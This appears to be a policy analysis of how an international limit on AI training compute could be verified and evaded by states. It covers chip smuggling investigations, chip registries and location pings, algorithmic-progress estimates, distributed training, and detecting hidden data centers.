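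If somebody diverted the roughly 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed, a single buyer could have supplied most of a year's inflow for the invented state. An enforcer therefore gains more from auditing the few largest buyers than from investigating university contracts.

### The investigations of late 2026

In November 2026 The New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, had been working for at least two years to get around Western chip controls. According to The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, led an effort that included helping Chinese companies buy and smuggle advanced chips. The ministry also gathered intelligence on the semiconductor industry and its supply chains. According to Faisal's *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign*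 (2026), the reporters, Chris Buckley and Julian E. Barnes, drew on serving and former security officials from Asia, the United States and Europe.

A day earlier, the same newspaper traced about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding through companies linked to the family or business associates of Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. It used corporate filings and a confidential analysis by Strider Technologies, a private intelligence firm. Some of the money paid for data centers that received Nvidia chips. The research did not establish whether the Chinese military had used them, according to The Hitavada. American officials allege that Alice Huang worked with Chinese intelligence, and China calls the espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

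If the reporting about the ministry is right, F could stay high even if police caught many ordinary traders, because an intelligence agency can supply cover companies and warn smugglers about investigations. The ministry would also know where some of the chips went, which would help if China joined a limit in good faith. Neither article suggests that the ministry was building a reserve to break a future treaty.

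On December 1, members of the House questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, behind closed doors for more than eleven hours. A senior Democrat said afterward that Huang had acknowledged that some chips were diverted to China (The New Indian Express, *US lawmaker says Nvidia chief acknowledged some chips 'diverted' to China*, 2026). Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

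Huang's account of Megaspeed changed between the two appearances, according to a comparison of his written statements in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026). In the first, Huang said that, as far as he knew, Megaspeed had not diverted any chips to China. In the second, he described only what he had believed at the time and added that Nvidia had teams looking into the matter.

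What Nvidia knew is still in dispute. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) describes Huang's defense as a claim of ignorance, and reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials told the company. The Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee spoke of "willful blindness" (CBS News, *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*, 2026).

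Either answer is a problem for a limit that relies on manufacturers to report where their chips are. If Nvidia didn't know, a manufacturer's sales records can fail to show where a very large customer's chips are. If it preferred not to know, the records depend on a company that profits from each sale. The published testimony confirms that this smuggling channel exists, but it includes no estimate of the amount smuggled, so it doesn't narrow the range for F.

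### A forecast for a covert project

The most developed forecast of a state's hidden stock of AI chips comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group recommends Plan A, a deal beginning in 2029 in which the United States and China monitor each other's chips and develop AI slowly.

The supplement *Covert AI Projects* estimates how much AI compute China could hide. It assumes that the diversion starts a year before the deal and that both sides are competent, and it counts China as successful if the United States never gets unambiguous evidence of a violation. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world by then, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median at publication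 was about 1.5 million, without adjusting for the chance that the United States finds the project later. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) simplifies this to 98.5% of chips traced and 1.5% hidden. That hidden share is slightly above the top of the supplement's range. The blog's author contributed to Plan A but doesn't speak for the project.

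The median is about 0.75% of world compute, well below the roughly 3% that smugglers had moved to China by the end of 2025. The comparison isn't exact, because smuggled chips escaped American export records, while Plan A's figure covers chips that would also stay hidden from a determined American search. The forecast depends heavily on the United States acting competently, and recent enforcement gives little reason for confidence. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, says the team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

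Nearly all of the forecast concerns S₀, the stock on the first day, because the two governments jointly control new chips once the deal begins, which limits later additions. Under the stock equation, a state that starts with 1.5 million H100-equivalents and loses 10% a year needs 150,000 new ones annually to keep its stock constant. The invented state's inflow of 60,000 would make a small stock grow, but this one would fall to about 1.15 million after five years.

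### What cutting the inflow achieves

The table below keeps the invented state's starting stock and loss rate and changes only the inflow. The last row uses Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling to China in 2025.

| Inflow per year | Stock after 5 years | Stock after 10 years | Long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 182,000 | 110,000 | 0 |
| 30,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 60,000 | 418,000 | 490,000 | 600,000 |
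| 120,000 | 654,000 | 869,000 | 1.2 million |
| 480,000 | 2.1 million | 3.1 million | 4.8 million |

Halving the inflow stops the stock from growing. Ending it altogether still leaves 182,000 H100-equivalents after five years, because the original chips wear out slowly. Inflow controls are therefore a very good way to prevent a large hoard, but they take a long time to eliminate one that already exists.

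The running example also assumes enforcement far better than today's. Its inflow of 60,000 H100-equivalents is about 0.2% of the 29 million that the world looks set to add in 2026. The inflow would be 870,000 at the 3% share that smugglers seem to have reached.

### Counting chips at the factory

Astral Codex Ten calls controlling the chip supply "easy", because the few chip designers and factories are all in the United States, China or places that depend on one of the two. The governments would order chipmakers to ship only to licensed customers, and each would send auditors to check. Astral Codex Ten says something like this is already in place and the deal would only tighten it.

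That seems right about chip production but too optimistic about what happens after chips leave the factory. Export restrictions already limit where Nvidia may sell, yet hundreds of thousands of chips left the factory legally and still reached China. Factory monitoring can establish how many chips exist, but not where they are a year later.

Production is still the right place to start, because every later check needs an accurate total. Inspectors would do best to count when wafers enter production, when the plant cuts and tests the chips, when a packaging plant joins each processor to its memory, and when the server maker installs it. A cheat would then have to falsify all the counts consistently, often at different companies and in different countries.

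Packaging is an especially useful checkpoint. A standard H100 has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 60,000 undeclared H100s would need 300,000 stacks. If memory makers deliver more stacks than the declared chips contain, inspectors know that something is wrong even if the chip factory's records look fine. Inspectors would also have to watch defective chips being destroyed, so that the count of working chips doesn't depend on whether the yield was 47% or 50%.

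If governments decided they could not monitor production, they could ban the manufacture of AI chips altogether. That would stop new supply, though a cheat could still divert chips already in circulation. It would also prevent all the permitted uses of new chips, so most proposals treat it as a fallback.

### Keeping track of chips after they leave

A chip registry is a database that records each chip's identity, owner, intended location and transfers. Each new owner must confirm receipt, so if a chip goes missing, the last confirmed owner is responsible. For export controls, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, recommends putting one body in charge of knowing where each chip should be, even if it changes hands several times. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, the chip designers, or trusted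 third parties. Without one body in charge, each company in the chain can truthfully report that it resold the chip.

A registry is only as reliable as the link between each entry and its physical chip. Allen's testimony cites a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, which found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China. When they heard that an inspection was coming, they attached the copies to other machines. An inspector who checked only serial numbers would have counted every server as present. Cryptographic identity is harder to copy. If each chip has to answer a random challenge using its own secret key, another machine can't pass with a copied serial number, although a state laboratory might eventually extract a key.

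Location verification would let the registry's operator check entries without visiting. CSET judged methods of checking where chips are on whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. GPS, network-based location, video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software fell short on security, and some had other weaknesses. Only in-person visits and ping-based location verification met all four criteria.

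In ping-based verification, a trusted server called a landmark sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the reply came from at most 200 kilometers away if it traveled through fiber, or 300 if it traveled at the speed of light. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would take at least 45 milliseconds by fiber. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can make a distant chip look near only if someone has copied its key to a machine close to the landmark.

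Timing can usually show which region a chip is in but not which building, because it is much less useful over short distances. For example, Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 kilometers apart, which adds only 0.3 milliseconds to the round trip, and ordinary delays in network equipment can easily hide that.

CSET describes the cost of a ping system as "feasible but non-trivial". Feldgoise told Tavenner that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. The advantage of pings grows with the number of chips, because adding a chip to the system costs very little. Inspections remain useful for following up on leads from pings. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, so that neither the chip's owner nor its seller controls the result.

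The authors expect location verification to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but they think its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. Feldgoise considers the amount of smuggling it would deter unknowable, which leaves the designer of a limit without a figure to put into F. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location verification anyway. CSET would first let companies try any method that meets its criteria, and have BIS decide later whether to mandate one.

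Chips that stop answering pings are a particular difficulty for a treaty, because a smuggler can unplug a chip instead of faking its location, and an unplugged chip then looks the same as a broken one. If 10% of chips wore out each year, about 5 million of the 50 million H100-equivalents projected for the end of 2026 would stop answering annually, more than eighty for each one that the invented state diverts. With pings, inspectors would quickly learn which chips had stopped answering, a big improvement on learning about a shipment two years later. But they would still have to see the dead chip, which is why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires officials to certify its destruction.

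CSET also designed its proposals for a government policing its own exports. Under a treaty, the country hosting the chips may itself be cheating. It could blame a network failure, refuse a follow-up visit on security grounds, or let its own agencies try to extract the chips' keys. Location verification would therefore work best against private smugglers in countries that cooperate. The treaty would have to specify what happens when a state can neither get a reply from a chip nor show inspectors that the chip is dead.

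### How long concentration will help

These controls are practical today because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Inspectors at a few dozen fabrication, memory and packaging sites could count nearly all new supply, and a maker that cheated would risk losing access to machines and materials it can't get elsewhere. A covert project that wanted its own factory would have to buy from the same suppliers.

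Foreign governments can learn about chip factories from orders for lithography machines, and can shut them down by withholding parts. Chinese self-sufficiency is the most likely thing to end this. In written testimony to the House select committee on China, Kyle Chan describes a drive to bring almost every stage of chip production inside China as American-led export controls cut off foreign supplies. If it succeeds, China could equip a new plant without any foreign supplier noticing and run it without foreign parts, though the total number of factories might still be small.

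Export controls reduce the number of chips that reach China now, but they also give China its strongest reason to build an industry outside foreign control. A joint limit could weaken that incentive by letting members buy monitored chips freely, and it would put inspectors inside Chinese plants as well as Taiwanese ones. Those inspections would be much easier to agree on before a self-sufficient industry exists, because foreign suppliers can still report how many machines they have delivered and to which plants. Later, inspectors would have to find the plants first, and missing a single one that made 5,000 H100-equivalents a month would be enough to supply the invented state's entire inflow.

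## Calculating how long the limit holds

How long a limit lasts against a cheat depends on how much training the hidden chips can do and how quickly better algorithms reduce the training a dangerous model needs. Simple arithmetic gives the amount of training the chips can do, but estimates of how quickly algorithms improve differ so much that the same limit could last two years under one estimate and twelve under another.

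### How long a training run takes

The equation for the size of a training run also gives its length:

seconds = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization)

Utilization is the share of its theoretical speed that a chip achieves. At 40%, a reasonable figure for a large run, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The optimistic assumptions of Scher and colleagues, used earlier to compare the proposed caps, make each chip 2.5 times as fast. The slower rate gives these run times:

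| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 2.3 hours | 10 days | 96 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 290 days | 7.9 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |

The 10²⁶ column matters most because it is close to what leading companies now use. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. The invented state could therefore match the training computation of most of these models in ten days, and a single hidden site with 10,000 chips could do so in under ten months.

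On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figure includes post-training, and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10²⁶, and that the implications depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Nesov is right about the implications, because a cheat with this many hidden chips could already train most of today's models. A new limit can therefore only hold back capabilities that take much more training.

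The table also understates how long a cheat would need, because it counts only the final run. A project also uses compute on small trial runs, comparisons of training data and large runs that fail partway. If only a quarter of the hidden chips' compute went into the final run, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 39 days instead of ten. A team that had someone else's complete recipe could skip many of the experiments.

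### From run time to durability

Suppose that a capability needs C FLOP with today's algorithms, that a one-year run on the hidden stock yields R, and that algorithms become g times as efficient each year. After t years the capability needs only C/gᵗ. The limit stops holding when this falls to R, which happens after

t = ln(C/R) ÷ ln g years

Equivalently, the cheat's effective compute grows from R until it reaches C. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since the start.

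If the invented state's stock stays at 300,000 H100-equivalents, R is about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If C is 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling that Kaplan gives for most of the 2026 Claude models, the state falls short by a factor of 26. Better algorithms close that gap in 1.8 years if they improve sixfold a year, in 4.7 years if they improve twofold, and in 12.5 years if they improve 1.3-fold.

The next table gives the durability in years for other stocks, with the same C. The top row uses the median forecast for a covert Chinese project from the supplement to *AI 2040*, and the bottom row uses the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored.

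| Hidden stock (H100e) | g = 6 | g = 3 | g = 2 | g = 1.5 | g = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| 300,000 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 4.7 | 8.1 | 12.5 |
| 30,000 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 8.0 | 13.8 | 21.3 |
| 16 | 7.3 | 11.9 | 18.9 | 32.3 | 50 |

Making the stock ten times smaller adds ln 10/ln g years, whatever its original size. That is 1.3 years at g = 6, 3.3 at g = 2 and 8.8 at g = 1.3. Finding the same share of hidden chips therefore gains almost seven times as much time when algorithms improve slowly (g = 1.3) as when they improve fast (g = 6). A government that only searched for chips and let research continue at full speed would gain little time.

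The bottom row shows why Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on chips alone. If efficiency triples every year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored must also shrink threefold each year. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall below a single H100 within three years. Koopmanschap and Barten make the same point about enforcement in general, arguing that more parties can commit a violation as the compute it requires falls.

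C is the least certain number in the calculation, because nobody knows how much training a dangerous capability needs. A tenfold error in C changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in the stock. If C is 10²⁸, the limit holds for 1.4 years instead of 4.7. If it is 10²⁷, the formula gives a negative number, so the state could train the model on the day the limit began.

The stock's own growth matters less. If it grows as projected earlier, the limit ends about one month sooner at g = 6, five months at g = 2 and almost two years at g = 1.3.

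The formula also assumes a one-year run, so the finished model appears a year after the limit stops holding. A cheat could choose a different length. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, but waiting means starting with better algorithms. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a rule from earlier work at Epoch AI, which says that the longest run worth doing lasts one year divided by the sum of the growth rates of hardware, software and spending, each expressed as a natural logarithm. This is about four and a half months at current rates, and 740 days at the much slower rates that Rahman assumes under a treaty.

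If a cheat has a fixed stock of chips, only its software improves, and the training run that finishes soonest lasts 1/ln g years, where g is the factor by which software improves each year. The run lasts seven months at g = 6 and almost four years at g = 1.3. At g = 1.3, the four-year run would produce the model after about 11 years, compared with 13.5 for a one-year run. Slowing research therefore delays the model somewhat less than the table indicates, although a longer run also gives the cheat's enemies more time to find it.

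### The evidence on algorithmic progress

Researchers measure g by comparing how much compute two sets of methods need to reach the same result. In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a new algorithm has a "compute-equivalent gain" of three if an old one needs three times as much compute to match its performance. Most recent estimates count better training data as well as better algorithms. Treaty designers need both included, since either would help someone violating the treaty.

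An early measurement came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, which makes g about 1.7. For language models, Scher and colleagues use a later estimate of g, three.

Ho, Denain and colleagues derived the sixfold figure in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a statistical model that places every AI model and every benchmark on one scale of capability and difficulty. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in how much compute went into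 them. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models were also gaining 0.297 units a year that extra compute didn't explain. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have needed to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The weak point is the 0.168, which is based on twelve models. The first two Llama families alone give g values of 5 and 4, but the third, Llama 3.1, gives 20. Ho and colleagues say they trust that last figure less but cannot explain it. Their overall range for g is 1 to 50. When they track the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rises to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

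Other researchers get much lower estimates by counting only some kinds of progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the transformer (the design behind modern language models), have probably raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. A tenfold gain over that period is about 30% a year, the source of the lowest g in the tables. The paper deliberately leaves out several other kinds of progress, so this rate is too low for a cheat who can use all of them.

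Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the separate contributions of better data and better models. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and text. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a rough total of 44 times over six years, or a g of about 1.9.

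These experiments used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of a frontier run. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models. They also think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible, a benefit that small-scale efficiency measurements would miss.

The last column shows what each estimate implies for the invented state with C at 10²⁹.

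| Source of estimate | What it covers | g | Durability (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| Scher and colleagues | Language models, historical trend | 3 | 3.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6 (1–50) | 1.8 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most efficient models | 9 (3–40) | 1.5 |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithm only | 1.3 | 12.5 |
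| Patel and Han | Small models, algorithms and data | 1.9 | 5.2 |

Even the better estimates may overstate g for a cheat, because some improvements work well only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a technique might produce a 1.1-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP and a fourfold gain at 10²⁵. The industry has scaled up its runs every year, so part of the measured gain comes from the scaling. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips can't scale up in the same way.

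Davidson thinks the correction is small if companies compare each new model with one from only a few months earlier. In one of his examples, a gain that looks threefold would be 2.5-fold with compute held constant. With that correction, the invented state's limit would last 3.6 years instead of 3.0, which seems a sensible adjustment. The invented state also has enough chips for a run far above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would benefit fully from existing techniques that only work at scale.

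If research is unrestricted, a g of three to six is a reasonable planning assumption. The hypothetical state would then break the limit after two or three years.

### Would a limit slow the research?

All of these measurements come from an industry that has thousands of researchers and spends more every year. A treaty could take away much of the money and many of the researchers, but people disagree about how much difference that would make.

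Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, and would restrict monitored training runs to an approved list of techniques. They think this is practical because so few people do the work. They estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, and inspectors could interview them and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people with ordinary hardware could escape notice.

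Rahman, who works at the same institute, assumes that software would still improve by 50% a year under such a treaty. That would give the invented state 8.1 years. The 50% figure came from correspondence with the people who drafted the treaty, who intend the ban to stop progress completely but expect some research to continue despite it. It is an educated guess, since no government has tried to stop a field of research this large and commercially valuable.

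A cheating government would exempt its own scientists from a research ban, so for the invented state, a ban works mostly by cutting off what everyone else discovers. The two best-developed plans differ on publication. The draft treaty forbids publishing banned research. Plan A, the US–China deal proposed in *AI 2040*, would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory (as backslashN summarizes it) that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. One commenter on the post concluded that covert projects are easier than was modeled for Plan A, so its pause can't last as long.

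That criticism looks right to the extent that the hidden stock is large. If all research were published, the hypothetical state could match the world's rate of progress without doing the research itself, since it could use results from monitored clusters hundreds of times the size of its own. If nothing were published, it would start with everything known on the first day and then rely on its own staff and experiments.

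How much a cheat could discover alone depends on how much compute experiments need. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools make engineers 1.6 times as fast but speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2, partly because experiments need compute as well as labor. If compute is such a bottleneck, taking it away should slow research considerably. A cheat would still have some help from AI, because a limit on training leaves existing models in use. A speed-up of 1.2 times would shorten a limit of 4.7 years to 3.9 years.

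Small experiments can also find large gains. Patel and Han's biggest runs would take about 26 minutes on 16 H100s, a cluster too small for the draft treaty to monitor, yet they were enough to detect a twelvefold improvement from data. A ban on research therefore has to cover the selection and generation of training data, as the draft treaty's definition of frontier methods does. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) offers a way to check how often small experiments find large gains. It traces the innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to the original papers and adds up the computation used in each paper's experiments. The totals show whether a discovery would have fit under a given cap, but they leave out failed ideas that nobody published.

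A shortage of chips would also hinder honest researchers more than a cheating state. The hypothetical state could set aside 30,000 chips for experiments, far more than any unmonitored laboratory would have, and shrink its final training run by only 10%. At g = 2, that would delay it by less than two months. Anyone designing a limit who expects a serious state program should probably not assume a g much below 1.5, even with a strict ban, and should assume 2 or 3 if research stays public.

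### Training across scattered sites

So far the calculation has treated the 300,000 chips as one machine. A cheater would prefer to spread them over many buildings, because small sites are harder to find. R depends partly on whether scattered chips can still train one model.

In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. Newer methods, mostly descended from one called DiLoCo, let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. This reduces the traffic so much that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these methods as a direct threat to one proposed safeguard, which would prevent training by restricting the bandwidth between groups of chips.

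*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that these methods also cope with unstable connections and become more effective as models grow. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes training a model with 2 billion parameters on a mix of Google chips, the slowest of which ran 18% behind the fastest. A covert project would probably have a mix of chips too, which might otherwise have made a smuggled stock less useful.

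The published runs are still small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but says it is unclear whether the methods can keep up with the frontier. The largest run that Rahman found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the threshold of the lowest proposed ban and a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP.

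Rahman built a simulator to estimate what larger distributed runs could achieve, and concludes that they could in principle break every existing or proposed threshold. Efficiency falls as the number of sites rises, mainly because the separate copies of the model diverge. But Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters, and describes the results above 10²⁶ FLOP as substantially uncertain. The invented state's one-year run would use almost forty times that much compute.

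Even a large loss of efficiency extends the limit only moderately. If scattering the chips wasted half of their work, R would halve and the limit would last five months longer at g = 6, one year longer at g = 2 or 2.6 years longer at g = 1.3. Wasting three quarters would double those extensions. A state willing to wait a year or two could therefore accept the loss in exchange for smaller sites. It could also choose a moderate split, such as thirty sites of 10,000 chips, which needs far fewer copies of the model than thousands of tiny sites.

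Distributed training matters most at the bottom of the durability table. If clusters below the declaration threshold can work together, the limit lasts only as long as all the clusters under one party's control would need to exceed it, rather than the longer time a single group of 16 H100s would need. Rahman favors chip registries, whistleblower programs and a limit on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters. A registry is especially useful here because an inefficient network needs more chips in total, so its operator has to keep more of them out of the records.

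### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that algorithms improve at a steady rate, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress in one step. If a leak or lucky discovery caused another jump of that size, it would shorten the limit more the better a research ban had kept g down. The limit would be 1.1 years shorter at g = 6, 2.8 years shorter at g = 2, and 7.5 years shorter at g = 1.3, where it would fall from 12.5 years to five.

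Progress sped up abruptly in 2026. OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This shows that a trend can hold for three years and then change abruptly. But g didn't necessarily rise sevenfold, because larger runs also reduce loss, and OpenAI measured the loss only on text from its own code.

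An enforcer might not notice such a break in time. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, though with frequent false alarms. Their method needs a steady supply of new frontier models to test, which would not exist under a limit. Scher and colleagues would monitor the medium-sized training runs that their treaty still allows, which should reveal progress in legal laboratories but not in a secret one.

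Copied model weights (a model's parameters) are a more basic problem, because anyone who has them can skip the pretraining run. If the invented state stole a model with the dangerous capability, C would drop to zero and the limit on training would not delay that capability. If it had a model that came close, C would be only the compute needed for the remaining improvement.

Many such starting points are already public. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above their 10²⁴ FLOP limit in mid-2025, and developers had released the weights of many of them. This is why the draft treaty has a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of older models. At the rate used here, 16 H100s would need six months to reach that cap, and the invented state would need 14 minutes. The hidden chips could also run thousands of copies of a stolen model, perhaps to help design its successor.

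Gains after pretraining are a related problem, because a g measured on pretraining alone leaves them out. Kaplan argues that pretraining loss can't be the only basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which they practice tasks and get rewards for success. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either and scored 137.

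A limit that counts only pretraining would miss the whole difference between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan warns that capping loss might also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The draft treaty avoids part of this problem by counting reinforcement learning toward its caps. But it doesn't count methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as better prompting, so a model that finished training under the caps could still become more capable afterward.

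## Searching for hidden data centers

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to remove. Investigators searching for a physical site therefore look for a large power supply or unusual cooling equipment. They can also look for the people and paperwork behind the site. Koopmanschap and Barten assess how conspicuous data centers of four sizes would be, assuming each H100-equivalent needs about 1 kW.

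| Size of site (H100e) | Power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Detectable if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large arrays of cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No distinguishing feature |

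Koopmanschap and Barten think a search can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider the larger size difficult to hide. They say the effect of concealment is very uncertain and that their 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source study. Smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

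The invented state's 300,000 H100-equivalents would fill three sites of the largest size or 3,000 of the smallest, so an enforcer who knew the exact total would still not know how hard the search would be.

### Records and permits

A search can reasonably start with records, because they can point to a site before anyone has to look at it. These include building permits, requests for grid connections, company filings and news reports. Anyone can read the public ones, but getting sales and customs records requires help from companies or governments. A permit can't show whether a new data center will hold AI chips or ordinary servers, and developers announce many projects that they never build.

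Where records are good, outsiders can learn a great deal about a site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data center in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 MW of power for its computers and a capital cost of $9 billion. It also lists four generations of Google chips that are probably inside. The researchers used satellite images, regulatory filings, a model for estimating power from cooling equipment, and data on the availability and efficiency of chips. But they can only guess that Google DeepMind uses the site.

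Epoch AI says some data centers are so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them, according to 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*. The group also warns that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI compute. A site just under 100 MW could hold nearly a third of the invented state's chips, so these smaller sites include many that a treaty inspector would care about. The search has these gaps even in the United States, where most owners have no reason to hide.

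Unlike cameras, documents can expose a cluster of any size. Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, signed a deal for 32 servers containing chips that the United States bars from export to China. A standard server of this type has eight chips, so the deal covered about 256 chips, or roughly 600 H100-equivalents. No satellite would notice a cluster that small. But Moonshot disputes the documents, and paperwork alone can't resolve such a dispute.

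### Satellite images

An enforcer can use satellites without anyone's permission, even against a hostile state. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include satellites.

The main sign of a hidden data center is its cooling equipment. A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but it gives off 10 MW of heat. To remove it, operators use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economical above 5 to 10 MW. Cooling towers are normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

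That 3% narrows the search less than it seems to, because the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, and well over 100,000 of the smaller ones have a cooling tower. An analyst would also have to recognize the type of equipment. At a 10 MW site, the towers stand in tall rows on the ground, while some commercial buildings have smaller units on the roof.

A data center with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. Manufacturers' designs for this size (1 MW) use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad. Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices use the same chillers. A data center with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-meter container, and its outdoor units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

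The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW comes from a program Joshua Clymer published in 2025 that classifies buildings in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centers are undetectable. A program that finds half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection limit could be anywhere in that range, which is roughly 3,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents.

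More seriously, Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the program misclassified other buildings as data centers. In a country with 5 million buildings, a false alarm rate of one in a thousand would produce 5,000 false leads, so a program that identified every large data center could still be nearly useless for finding hidden ones.

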